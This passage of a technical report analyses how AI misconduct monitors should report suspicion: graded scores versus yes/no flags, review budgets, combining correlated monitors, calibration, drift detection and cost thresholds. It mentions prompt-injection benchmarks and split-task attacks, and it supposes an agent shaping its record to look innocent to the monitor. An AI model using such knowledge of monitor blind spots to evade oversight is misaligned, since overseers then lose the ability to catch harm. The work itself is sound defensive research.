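where 0.081 is the share of answers that were wrong. So the verdict could have found at most 20% of the errors, while the token probability from the same judgement found 31%. For Llama on MATH, the limit is 7.2%, against 8.0% for the token probability. In the other four tests, the limit is too loose to show which would have done better.

### When the number of flags doesn't match the team

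An operator can avoid much of the loss by choosing a threshold that flags as many runs as the team can read. In the example, however, the scores allow only a few possible totals. Thresholds of 5, 4, 3 and 2 flag 40, 155, 575 and 2,090 runs respectively. A team with time for 300 would have too many to read at a threshold of 3 and time left over at a threshold of 4.

If the operator chooses a threshold of 3, the team reads a random 300 of the 575 flagged runs and finds about 39 harmful ones. If the operator chooses 4, the team reads all 155 flagged runs, finds 55 harmful ones, and has 145 reviews left. Using those on random unflagged runs finds less than one more harmful run on average. With the scores, the team would use them on runs that scored 3 and find about 7 more.

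A graded score can have the same problem if too many benign runs receive the top score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on prompt injection, in which a tool's output contains malicious instructions for the agent. One monitor gave scores from 1 to 10, averaged over five readings, but 63% of benign runs reached the maximum, so no threshold could keep false positives within the 10% limit. The monitor judged the intent of everything in the conversation, and the benign runs also contained malicious instructions, which the agent had refused. The same model caught 99.7% of the harmful runs within that limit when it judged only the agent's current action.

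Even a well-chosen threshold can produce too many or too few flags when the agents' work changes. If the false positive rate in the example doubled from 5% to 10%, the monitor would raise 1,075 flags instead of 575. A team that reads flags in order of arrival would fall further behind with every batch and would reach the most suspicious runs no sooner than the others. A team with scores could still read the highest-scoring runs first, though it would also leave more runs unread.

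Operators can adjust the workload as well as the threshold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. The system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers when the load exceeds that maximum. Sending people more cases than they can handle may reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires as cases accumulate and finds that safety first rises and then falls as the system refers more actions. This result depends on the assumed fatigue, and no experiment with real reviewers has confirmed it.

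### Runs that arrive one at a time

An operator can sort runs by suspicion score only after collecting them all. A company that reviews yesterday's runs each morning can do this, but an agent that copied out private data will have had hours to use it. To act sooner, the operator has to decide whether to review each run as it arrives, without knowing what will come later, so it needs to set a threshold in advance. Social media companies face the same problem with harmful posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the typical solution as a fixed threshold on estimated harmfulness that determines which posts go to human reviewers.

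Suppose the 10,100 runs in the example arrive in random order and the team can still review only 100. With a threshold of 5, the team would use only about 40 reviews and find 30 harmful runs. With a threshold of 4, it would run out of reviews about two thirds of the way through, after finding about 35 harmful runs. Nobody would read any run from the last third, however suspicious it was.

Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, study this kind of choice. An employer interviews n candidates in turn, can hire k of them, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. Arlotto and Gurvich compare each hiring rule with the best possible result, which is to see all the candidates first and hire the best k. Rules fixed in advance generally fall short by an amount that grows with the square root of n, and they tend to fill the positions too early.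 A rule that adjusts to the number of positions and candidates remaining falls short by no more than a fixed amount, however large n is.

Under their rule, the team in the example divides its remaining reviews by the number of runs still to come. It reads every run that scores 5, and reads a 4 only while this ratio is above 0.97%, which is the share of runs that score 5 plus half the share that score 4. The ratio starts at 0.99%, so the team reads both. If it uses its reviews too quickly, the ratio falls and the team skips the 4s until the ratio rises above 0.97% again.

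The guarantee assumes that runs arrive independently and that the team knows how common each score is, and it is weaker when some scores are very rare, as a 5 is here. Real agents may produce bursts of similar failures, and the mixture of scores can change. For the same reason, a threshold that works well on past runs can do worse on new ones. Pramod and colleagues studied attacks where a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and measured how often a monitor's first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the point where the harm was complete. For monitors using Gemma 4, that rate fell by about 12 percentage points on average when they fixed the threshold on separate runs instead of choosing the best one for the test runs.

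A team that receives only flags can't follow Arlotto and Gurvich's rule. When it starts to run out of reviews, it can't become more selective and can only skip flagged runs at random.

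## Combining monitors and changing the threshold later

An operator who runs two monitors on the same work must combine their outputs into one judgement. Suppose both have the error rates of the monitor in the invented example, and one flags a run while the other doesn't. Given only the flags, the probability that the run is harmful is 3.8%. Given the scores, it could be as low as 0.6% (for scores of 3 and 1) or as high as 75% (for scores of 5 and 2).

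### Adding up the evidence

These figures assume that the monitors err independently. Among harmful runs, one monitor's score doesn't help to predict the other's, and the same is true among benign runs. The probability of a pair of scores is then the product of the two separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratios (LR) multiply and their logarithms add:

log LR(s₁, s₂) = log LR(s₁) + log LR(s₂).

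If one monitor flags and the other does not, their likelihood ratios are 15 and 0.26, which multiply to about 3.9. With prior odds of 0.01, the posterior odds are 0.039, or a probability of 3.8%. If the monitors instead report scores of 5 and 2, the likelihood ratios are 300 and 1. The first score raises the probability to 75%, and the second leaves it unchanged.

The operator can flag every run whose total is above a threshold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on software that blocks agents' actions, uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that no other rule blocks fewer permitted actions for the same share of missed violations. The table gives the TPR for one and two copies of the invented monitor, assuming the operator chooses at random among tied runs to meet each FPR limit exactly.

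| FPR | One monitor's flags | Two monitors' flags | One monitor's scores | Two monitors' scores |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 22.5% | 30% | 58% |
| 1% | 15% | 59% | 55% | 80% |
| 5% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 91% |

At an FPR of 5%, adding the second monitor's flags doesn't improve the TPR, while adding its scores raises it from 75% to 91%. Acting only when both monitors flag a run gives an FPR of 0.25% and a TPR of 56%. Acting when at least one flags it gives an FPR of 9.75% and a TPR of 94%. To reach an FPR of exactly 5%, the operator has to act on every run with two flags and a random half of the runs with one, which brings the TPR back to 75%. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, proved that this happens with any two independent detectors that have the same error rates. At least three such detectors are needed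 to improve on the TPR of a single detector at the same FPR.

### The best vote when only flags arrive

Engineers worked on this problem decades before language models, because radar and sonar stations often had too little bandwidth to send raw data to a central computer. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best way to combine yes/no decisions from independent detectors. Each monitor i contributes

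- log(TPRᵢ/FPRᵢ) if it flags the run
- log[(1 − TPRᵢ)/(1 − FPRᵢ)] if it doesn't.

As before, the system adds log likelihood ratios, this time for the monitors' flags, and flags the run if the sum exceeds a threshold.

Suppose monitor A is the monitor from the example, and monitor B is stricter, with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 0.5%. In natural logarithms, A contributes 2.7 when it flags a run and −1.3 when it doesn't. B contributes 4.4 or −0.5. If only A flags a run, the sum is 2.2 and the probability of harm is 8%. If only B does, the sum is 3.0 and the probability is 17%. A vote count would treat both cases the same. B's flags should count for more than A's because B rarely raises a false alarm, and its non-flags should count for less because B misses most harmful runs.

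When all the monitors have the same error rates, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to counting alarms. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, call this a k-out-of-n rule, where the system raises an alarm if at least k of n detectors do. They also report that neither requiring every detector to agree nor acting on any single alarm is the best rule when there are many detectors.

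The weights depend on each monitor's TPR and FPR, and *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target* (2016) notes that detection rates are seldom known. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes estimating these rates by counting how often each detector agrees with the combined decision of the others. If most AI monitors missed the same kind of misconduct, the estimates would be wrong. The one monitor that flagged it would appear to be raising false alarms and would be given less weight.

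Even with perfect weights, the vote can use only the information in the flags. Thomopoulos and colleagues measured the resulting loss for four independent sensors, each with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. They compared yes/no decisions with raw readings, and with decisions that included one extra bit indicating high or low confidence.

| What each sensor sends | Combined FPR | Combined TPR |
|---|---:|---:|
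| Decision only | 1.4% | 99.95% |
| Decision and one confidence bit | 0.13% | 99.98% |
| Raw reading | 0.1% | 99.98% |

Adding a confidence bit to each yes/no decision removed about nine tenths of the false alarms and worked nearly as well as using the raw readings. A decision with a confidence bit is a four-level score, so most of the gain came from increasing the number of levels from two to four. The example assumes that the readings follow bell curves, with harmful and benign cases much further apart than they are for most AI monitors.

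### Errors that monitors share

If two monitors always make the same mistakes, the second adds no evidence, however the operator combines their outputs. In the example, flags from two independent monitors make a run 69% likely to be harmful. If the second monitor is a duplicate of the first, the probability is still 13%, as with one flag. Using scores doesn't prevent an operator from counting the same evidence twice. If two duplicate monitors both report a 5, treating the scores as independent gives a probability of 99.9% when it should be 75%.

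Correcting for shared errors takes a lot of data. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated decisions. The extended rule needs the correlations among every pair of monitors, every group of three and so on, measured separately for harmful and benign runs. Five monitors would require 26 correlations for each type of run. The operator could instead count how often each combination of outputs occurs in labelled runs. This takes less data with flags, since two monitors produce four combinations of flags but 25 combinations of five-level scores. If the operator had 100 harmful runs, each combination of scores would have an average of only four.

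Language models do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers answer questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured the average correlation φ between the models' errors and calculated the number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth:

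effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

With φ at 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

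Voting rules that weighted models by accuracy, or estimated their error rates with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap. People often disagreed on these language questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't choose. Misconduct monitors may share more or fewer errors than these models did. An operator can check by calculating φ on labelled runs before paying for another monitor.

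### Averaging severity scores from different models

Apollo Research's calibration study of July 2026 also tested combinations of its 16 models as monitors. The 2,904 runs covered five kinds of failure: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions and wider security problems. Apollo compared the monitors' scores with reference scores in two ways. Spearman correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores agree in order, and is 1 when the order is identical. Mean absolute error is the average distance between a monitor's score and the reference score.

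Averaging scores from different models improved both correlation and error. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest correlation of any single model, at 0.90. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a third member raised it to 0.92. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error of any single model, at 0.90 points. Adding Opus 4.8 lowered it to 0.85, and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third member lowered it to 0.82. Apollo picked these combinations because they did best on the same runs used to measure the gains, so it treats the gains as upper limits. Apollo puts the cost per run at $0.42 for Opus 4.8 and $0.89 for its recommended combination of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

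Averaging scores from different models consistently did better than averaging repeated scores from one model. Repetition averages out a model's random variation but not its bias, and the largest models gained little from it because their scores already varied little. Claude models tend to score low and some others tend to score high, so averaging them offsets some of the bias and brings the result closer to the reference.

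The best combinations always used monitors from more than one developer. Claude models' errors correlated with each other at up to 0.78, and GPT-5.4's errors correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.76. By Kohli's formula, two monitors whose errors correlate at 0.78 are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent monitors. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern.

Apollo's main reservation is that language models also produced the reference scores. The researchers refined the pipeline that generated those scores until it matched their own judgement in 99 of the 100 runs they checked, but it could still be wrong, and a monitor in this study does well by agreeing with it. This may favour combinations in particular, because the pipeline also combined the judgements of several models before reviewing them. An average of several models might therefore agree with the reference more closely partly because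 the two were made in similar ways. The finding that mixing model families beats calling the same model repeatedly is more convincing than the exact size of the gain, because there is a clear reason for it and Kohli also found shared errors when using human labels.

Apollo averaged the scores instead of adding log likelihood ratios. Averaging makes sense for severity, because if two monitors each judge an incident to be a 5, the best estimate is still about 5. But two independent findings that would each raise the probability of harm from 1% to 75% together raise it to 99.9%. Because a severity score is not a probability, an operator who wants to use it as evidence must first count how often each score occurs on harmful and benign runs. Apollo doesn't report those counts, or the TPR and FPR of its combinations.

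### Applying a new threshold to old runs

Suppose the operator in the example gives the agents access to customer data and then wants to recheck last month's runs with a threshold of 2. If the scores were saved, a database query returns the 1,515 additional runs. If only the flags were saved, the operator has to write a more sensitive question and have a monitor check all 9,525 unflagged runs again. At $0.04 to $0.42 per run, the range for the single models Apollo recommends, that would cost about $380 to $4,000.

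The new question may also put the boundary somewhere the operator didn't intend. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested how well language models detect several kinds of misbehaviour under different prompts. When the prompt asked for evidence, monitors missed fewer safety and permission violations, but their false alarms rose sharply. For sycophancy and bias, they missed many cases and raised few false alarms under every prompt. Rewording the prompt therefore moves the boundary by different amounts for different kinds of misbehaviour, and an operator can't know how far it moved without another test on labelled runs.

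Apollo favours scores because they let the user set the threshold. It also argues that a monitor trained to give severity scores can work with any threshold, whereas developers would have to retrain a yes/no monitor each time the threshold moved. Apollo did no training in this study, so it hasn't tested the claim about retraining.

Researchers also reuse stored scores. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies monitors that check the messages agents send one another. The researchers saved the language model's risk scores for several categories and the results of simpler rule-based checks, then compared ways of combining them without running the model again. One version, which used Qwen3, flagged a message only if both the rules and the model flagged it. It raised false alarms on 0.6% of benign messages but caught only 20% of harmful ones.

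Separate flags from each component would have been enough for that comparison, but the researchers also tested new thresholds. They divided each category's risk score by its usual threshold and kept the largest result. A cut-off of 1 reproduced the original flags, and a lower cut-off reduced every category's threshold by the same proportion. The operator can therefore adjust a single number even when the categories have different thresholds.

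### Why one threshold doesn't suit every monitor

A user choosing a threshold can get it wrong by assuming that a 7 means the same thing from every monitor. In a second run from Apollo, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file and correctly noted that tokens of this type are public by design. The reference score for this run was 2, compared with 8 for the production pipeline run described earlier.

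| Monitor | Pipeline run (reference 8) | Token run (reference 2) | Thresholds that flag only the pipeline run |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 | 2 to 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 | None |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Mean of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 3.7 | 4 to 6 |

No single threshold suits both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8. A threshold of 7 works for GPT-5.4, but Opus 4.8 would then miss the pipeline run. Lowering it to 5 works for Opus 4.8 but would make GPT-5.4 flag the harmless token. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each give both runs the same score, so no threshold can separate the runs. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens, but Apollo found the same general patterns across its dataset.

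Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't fully correct these differences because, as Apollo notes, a model can score minor problems too high and serious ones too low. Some errors also depend on the setting. Claude models often identify a violation and then discount it because the work appears local or internal, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often treats violations as production incidents whatever the context. A threshold chosen on test-environment runs could therefore be wrong for production runs, even with the same model.

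Editing the prompt can have a similar effect. In *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), Apollo Research began with a prompt of about 281 lines and removed one part at a time. Three models scored 1,094 runs with each version. The full prompt gave an average error of 0.975 points and a Spearman correlation of 0.827.

| Part removed | Change in average error | Change in Spearman correlation |
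|---|---:|---:|
| Scoring rubric | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Worked example | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Written reasoning | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Nearly everything except written reasoning | +0.471 | −0.021 |

The researchers estimate that changes of up to about 0.04 points in error or 0.05 in correlation could be chance. By that standard, only removing the written reasoning clearly worsened both calibration and ranking. Removing the rubric, which describes what each score from 1 to 10 means, worsened calibration but had no detectable effect on ranking. Removing nearly everything except the reasoning instructions raised the average error by almost half, but the change in ranking could still be chance.

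The rubric result is partly circular, as Apollo acknowledges, because the pipeline that set the reference scores used the same rubric, and a monitor without the rubric has no information about that scale. The result still matters to an operator who sets a threshold under one prompt and then edits the prompt, because the edit can raise or lower the scores without making the ranking worse.

A small change in the average score can greatly change the number of flags if many runs score close to the threshold. Suppose a new prompt makes the invented monitor give a score of 3 to a tenth of the runs it used to score 2. This affects about 150 of the 10,100 runs and raises the average score by only 0.015 points, but the number of flags rises from 575 to about 727, and nearly all of the new ones are false alarms.

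An operator can reset the threshold after each change of model or prompt instead of relying on the score's absolute value. The method in *Back to Basics* needs only benign runs to do this, and it works as long as the monitor still ranks runs correctly. Someone who receives only flags from an outside supplier can measure the new false positive rate on benign runs but can't correct it.

### Changes that leave the flags the same

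Stored scores also help operators notice when the agents or the monitor have changed. Suppose half of the 8,000 benign runs that scored 1 last month score 2 this month. With a threshold of 3, the monitor still raises 575 flags, so a chart of monthly flags stays flat, but the number of runs scoring 2 rises from 1,515 to 5,515. A similar shift next month could push thousands of runs to 3 and overwhelm the review team.

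Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, analyses which changes a yes/no output conceals. The paper is about language models that grade another model's answers during training, where the grades serve as rewards, but the mathematics applies to any thresholded score. Cole treats each verdict as an unseen score S compared with a threshold τ. A stretch moves every score away from the threshold, or towards it, in proportion to its distance:

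S′ = τ + d(S − τ), with d > 0.

With a threshold of 3 and d = 1.5, scores of 2, 2.8 and 4 become 1.5, 2.7 and 4.5. No score crosses the threshold, so no verdict changes. With several criteria, the verdicts also stay the same, and so does the pattern of which criteria tend to pass or fail together.

A third grade can reveal the stretch if the scores follow a normal distribution, also called Gaussian. Let μ be the mean of the scores and σ their standard deviation. The share above a threshold τ is

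Φ((μ − τ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A yes/no output reveals only this share, and therefore only the ratio (μ − τ)/σ. A stretch multiplies both parts of the ratio by d and leaves it unchanged. Three grades need two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which reveal two ratios. Subtracting one from the other gives (τ₂ − τ₁)/σ. If the thresholds are fixed, this determines σ, and then μ, so a stretch can't leave all three shares unchanged.

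For example, suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so 15.9% are above 3. If each score's distance from 3 is multiplied by 1.5, the mean becomes 1.5 and the standard deviation becomes 1.5, but 15.9% are still above 3. A middle grade from 2 to 3, however, would contain 34% of the scores before the change and 21% after it.

Cole measured the size of this effect using a small Qwen model trained on mathematics problems from MATH and university science problems from SciBench. A larger Qwen model graded each answer on seven criteria as not met, partly met or fully met. Cole fitted normal distributions to the grades of 8,192 early answers from each collection, then stretched one criterion at a time, for 14 stretches in all. With pass/fail grades, all 14 left the distribution of verdicts unchanged, as expected from the algebra. With three grades and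 a stretch of 1.5, the total variation distance between the original and stretched distributions, which is zero if they are identical, was between 0.023 and 0.115. A statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time from 1,024 answers.

That detection rate is an upper limit because the test used the exact distributions before and after the change. An operator would have to estimate the first and wouldn't know the second. Cole also created the stretches artificially, so the experiment doesn't show how often they occur in practice. Detection would probably be harder for a misconduct monitor, because only 4% of runs in the invented example scored 3, while the middle grade contained about 17% of Cole's ratings. Suspicion scores that cluster at 1 also don't follow a normal distribution.

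The proof also requires the thresholds between grades to stay fixed. In Cole's data they appeared to drift during training, considerably more than sampling error would explain. A change in the mixture of grades could then come from the judge instead of the answers. An operator can check for this by rescoring the same set of old runs each month. If their scores change by more than the monitor's normal variation, the monitor has changed, for example because the provider updated the model. If they don't, the new runs probably differ from the old ones.

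More grades would catch more kinds of change, because movement within a grade stays hidden. Cole recommends at least three. Finer scales reveal no additional stretches under the normal model, and they add thresholds that must stay fixed. Cole also tried to model genuine improvement as a change in one quality that affects all the criteria. This roughly fitted the mathematics and science data but failed on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, where it did worse than assuming no change.

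Even continuous scores don't reveal some changes. If every criterion shifts in proportion to its dependence on that common quality, the result looks exactly like genuine improvement. Cole constructed two such cases with identical grades in all 2,187 possible combinations, although their predicted accuracy on the problems differed by 18 percentage points. Several searches of real training data found no exact case. A misconduct monitor would face the same problem if an agent learned to make its record look more innocent in every respect the monitor checks. The agent's suspicion scores would fall just as they would if it had started to behave better. To tell the difference, the operator would need other evidence, such as human review of a random sample of low-scoring runs.

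## When yes/no or a few levels are enough

Some operators make only one fixed decision about each run, such as whether to review it, and never rank runs, combine monitors or move the threshold. For them, a label for the best action is as useful as the score, and the monitor needs no more labels than there are actions.

### One label for each action

Let the operator have k possible actions. For each score s, the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, which *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* calls the Bayes action:

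a*(s) = the action a that minimises E[cost of a | s].

Now let the monitor report a*(s) instead of s. An operator who follows this label takes the same action on every run as one who sees the score, so the total cost is the same. The operator also has no reason to depart from the label. If A is the set of scores that receive the label a, then for any other action b

Σ P(s) E[cost of a | s] ≤ Σ P(s) E[cost of b | s], summing over the scores in A,

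because the inequality holds for each score separately. There are at most k different labels, so k labels are enough, and a choice between two actions needs only a yes or no.

In the invented example, suppose a review costs 1 unit and always finds any harm, while a missed harmful run costs 50. If a run has a probability p of being harmful, leaving it unread costs 50p on average, so a review is worthwhile when p is above 1/50, or 2%. A run that scored 3 is 4.8% likely to be harmful and a run that scored 2 is 1.0% likely, so the best threshold is 3. With either the flag or the score, 575 reviews and 25 missed harmful runs cost a total of 1,825 units. The flag keeps only about 70% of the score's information about harm, but the other 30% wouldn't change which runs the operator reviews.

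A third action can require a third label. Suppose the operator can also halt an agent immediately and review the run later. Halting the agent after a benign run wastes 10 units of work, and letting it continue after a harmful run allows 10 units of damage before a reviewer arrives.

| Action | Cost if benign | Cost if harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave unread | 0 | 50 |
| Review first | 1 | 11 |
| Halt at once, then review | 11 | 1 |

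Leaving the run alone now has the lowest expected cost below a probability of 2.5%, reviewing it first has the lowest from 2.5% to 50%, and halting it has the lowest above 50%. The monitor needs three labels: one for scores of 1 and 2, one for 3 and 4, and one for 5. These labels give a total cost of 2,375 units, the same as all five scores. The flag alone gives 2,575, because the operator has to treat the 40 runs that scored 5 like the other flagged runs.

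Doctors face a similar choice between ruling out a disease, ordering another test and starting treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer separated these three actions with two probability thresholds.

### When the label's author wants something else

Economists use the same argument to study persuasion, where a sender decides what to reveal to a receiver who then acts. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) shows that a sender limited to k signals can do best by using each one to recommend a different action. The sender loses nothing by merging two signals that lead to the same action.

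In persuasion, however, the best scheme is the one that is best for the sender. Suppose a supplier gets the blame for missed harm but doesn't pay for reviews, so it flags every run that scores 2 or more. A flagged run then has a 4.3% chance of being harmful, which is above the operator's 2% break-even point. The operator therefore reviews all 2,090 flagged runs, and its total cost is 2,590 units instead of 1,825. The flag is worth following, but the operator would do better with the score.

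*Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) shows how fragile such recommendations can be. Suppose a third of apples are good, and a buyer gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 from a bad one. The seller labels all the good apples and 49.9% of the bad ones "probably good". The buyer then believes that an apple with this label has just over a 50% chance of being good, and buys it. If the buyer initially believed that only 32% of apples were good, that chance would fall below 50% and the seller would sell nothing. The paper also gives a two-action case in which recommending a single action gets the sender at most half of what a richer set of signals would, because the receiver may choose any nearly optimal action.

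Small errors in setting the threshold do less harm when the monitor's builder shares the operator's interests. They change the action only on runs near the break-even point, where the two actions are almost equally good.

### Four conditions, and what happens without them

Even with shared interests, k labels are sure to be enough only under these conditions:

- The builder knows the operator's costs and the base rate, and neither changes.
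- Everyone who uses the label faces the same decision with the same costs.
- Nobody combines the label with other evidence about the run.
- The best action for one run doesn't depend on the other runs.

The proof also assumes that the operator wants the lowest average cost. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion (2026)* notes that recommending an action may not be enough when the receiver isn't neutral about risk, and that recommending a belief can work instead. For a monitor, that would mean reporting a probability of harm.

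If a missed harmful run costs 200 units instead of 50, the break-even probability falls to 0.5% and runs that scored 2 become worth reviewing. With the score, the operator reviews 2,090 runs and misses 10 harmful ones, for a total cost of 2,090 + 10 × 200 = 4,090 units. With only the flag, the operator's best choice is still to review the 575 flagged runs and miss 25 harmful ones, for a total of 575 + 25 × 200 = 5,575 units. The flag leads to the same reviews as the score only while a missed harmful run costs between about 21 and 101 times as much as a review.

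Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the general formula for the break-even probability t. It uses the costs of a false positive, a false negative, a true positive and a true negative:

t = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN).

In the example, C_FP and C_TP are both 1, C_TN is 0 and C_FN is 50, so t is 1/50. Wynants and colleagues apply the formula to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They set the cost of a missed cancer at 95, a detected cancer at 15, an unnecessary operation at 5 and a correctly untreated patient at 0. These values give a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%.

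A threshold of 31% would minimise the number of misclassified patients in the study's data, but choosing it for that reason assumes that a missed cancer and a false positive are equally bad. ADNEX detects 98% of cancers at a threshold of 6% and 88% at 31%. The higher threshold reduces the false positive rate from 39% to 15%, but when the two errors are weighted as above, the total harm is about a third higher. An operator who picks the threshold with the fewest errors on labelled runs also assumes, without saying so, that misses and false alarms are equally bad.

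A lower base rate and new evidence of innocence both multiply the odds of harm by a number less than one. The odds fall by a factor of ten if the base rate drops tenfold, to 10 harmful runs for every 10,000 benign ones. They fall by the same factor if the base rate stays the same but a separate check finds an innocent explanation that is ten times as common on benign runs as on harmful ones, whatever their score.

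| Output | Probability of harm before | Probability after | Worth reviewing at a 2% break-even? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Score 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% | No, before and after |
| Score 3 | 4.8% | 0.5% | Only before |
| Score 4 | 21.7% | 2.7% | Yes, before and after |
| Score 5 | 75% | 23% | Yes, before and after |
| Flag | 13% | 1.5% | Only before |

At the lower base rate, an operator who sees only the flag should stop reviewing these runs, including those that scored 5, which are still 23% likely to be harmful. Reviewing nothing results in a loss of 500 units. An operator with the scores would review the runs that scored 4 or 5, reducing the loss to about 330.

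When several readers use the same monitor, they may need more than two labels. Suppose one team loses 50 units from a missed harmful run and another loses 200. The first needs a threshold of 3 and the second a threshold of 2, so no single flag suits both. Three labels, for scores of 1, 2, and 3 to 5, are enough. In general, if every decision depends only on the probability of harm, a reader choosing among k actions needs at most k − 1 thresholds, so m such readers need at most m(k − 1) + 1 labels. Ten teams with different yes/no decisions could therefore need 11 labels, more than a ten-point scale has.

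Even experts on the same problem can disagree about the threshold. Wynants and colleagues describe American guidelines that lowered the risk threshold for preventing heart disease in 2013, and later guidelines from another body that raised it.

With **a fixed review budget**, whether a run deserves a review depends on how suspicious the other runs are. That is why, in 100 reviews, even three labels found fewer harmful runs than the score did. The k-actions argument still applies to the batch as a whole, but the action is now a choice of 100 runs out of 10,100. A monitor given the whole batch and the budget can flag exactly the 100 most suspicious runs. If the budget then changes to 150, the operator can't tell from the flags which 50 to add.

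### Net benefit when costs are uncertain

Few operators can put an exact price on a missed harmful run, but many could give a range. Medical researchers use decision curve analysis to compare tests over such a range. It calculates the net benefit of acting on a test at each break-even probability t. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the formula

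net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n cases. The factor t/(1 − t) converts false alarms into the equivalent number of harmful runs found. At a break-even probability of 2% it is 1/49, because a wasted review costs 1 unit and finding a harmful run saves 50 − 1 = 49.

A graded model flags different cases as t changes. Vickers and colleagues give a yes/no test's positive results a probability of 1 and its negative results a probability of 0, so that its verdicts stay the same at every t. The table shows the invented monitor's net benefit, multiplied by n so that the unit is harmful runs found per batch.

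| Break-even probability | Follow the flag | Use the score | Review everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 72.5 | 79.9 | 49.7 |
| 2% | 64.8 | 64.8 | −104 |
| 10% | 19.4 | 43.9 | −1,011 |
| 20% | −50 | 30 | −2,400 |
| 50% | −425 | 20 | −9,900 |

At 0.5%, the score's net benefit exceeds the flag's by the equivalent of finding about 7.5 more harmful runs. Each one found saves 199 units at that level, so this is the same as the 1,485-unit difference between the totals of 5,575 and 4,090. Above about 13%, following the flag is worse than reviewing nothing, which always has a net benefit of zero.

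*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends the option with the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. An operator who thinks that missing a harmful run is as bad as doing 30 to 90 reviews can therefore use the flag without loss, but one who can only narrow the range to between 30 and 300 should ask for the score.

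Net benefit also depends on calibration, unlike the AUROC. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by ten leaves its AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would then be told it is 4%. A monitor that chose its labels from probabilities that were too low would recommend too few reviews. An operator could correct the mistake with the scores and some runs whose true status is known, but not with the monitor's labels alone.

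### One calibrated threshold in practice

A program that has to stop a language model or let it continue comes close to meeting the four conditions. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single threshold works for this decision. A second model, the verifier, reads the output as it appears and gives it a safety score at each step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a fixed threshold λ.

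The researchers chose λ using labelled outputs, with two kinds of guarantee. The first, conformal risk control, keeps the false positive rate at or below a chosen limit ε on average over the sets of labelled outputs that the operator might have drawn. If k of n safe outputs would trigger an alarm, the rule picks the largest λ for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 1,000 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, λ can allow at most 49 false alarms. The second guarantee is stricter because it keeps the false positive rate within the limit for all but a small chosen share of the possible sets of labelled outputs. It usually requires a more cautious threshold and more labelled data.

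Both count an output as a false alarm if any of its steps triggers one, so longer runs have higher false alarm rates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive over ten independent checks.

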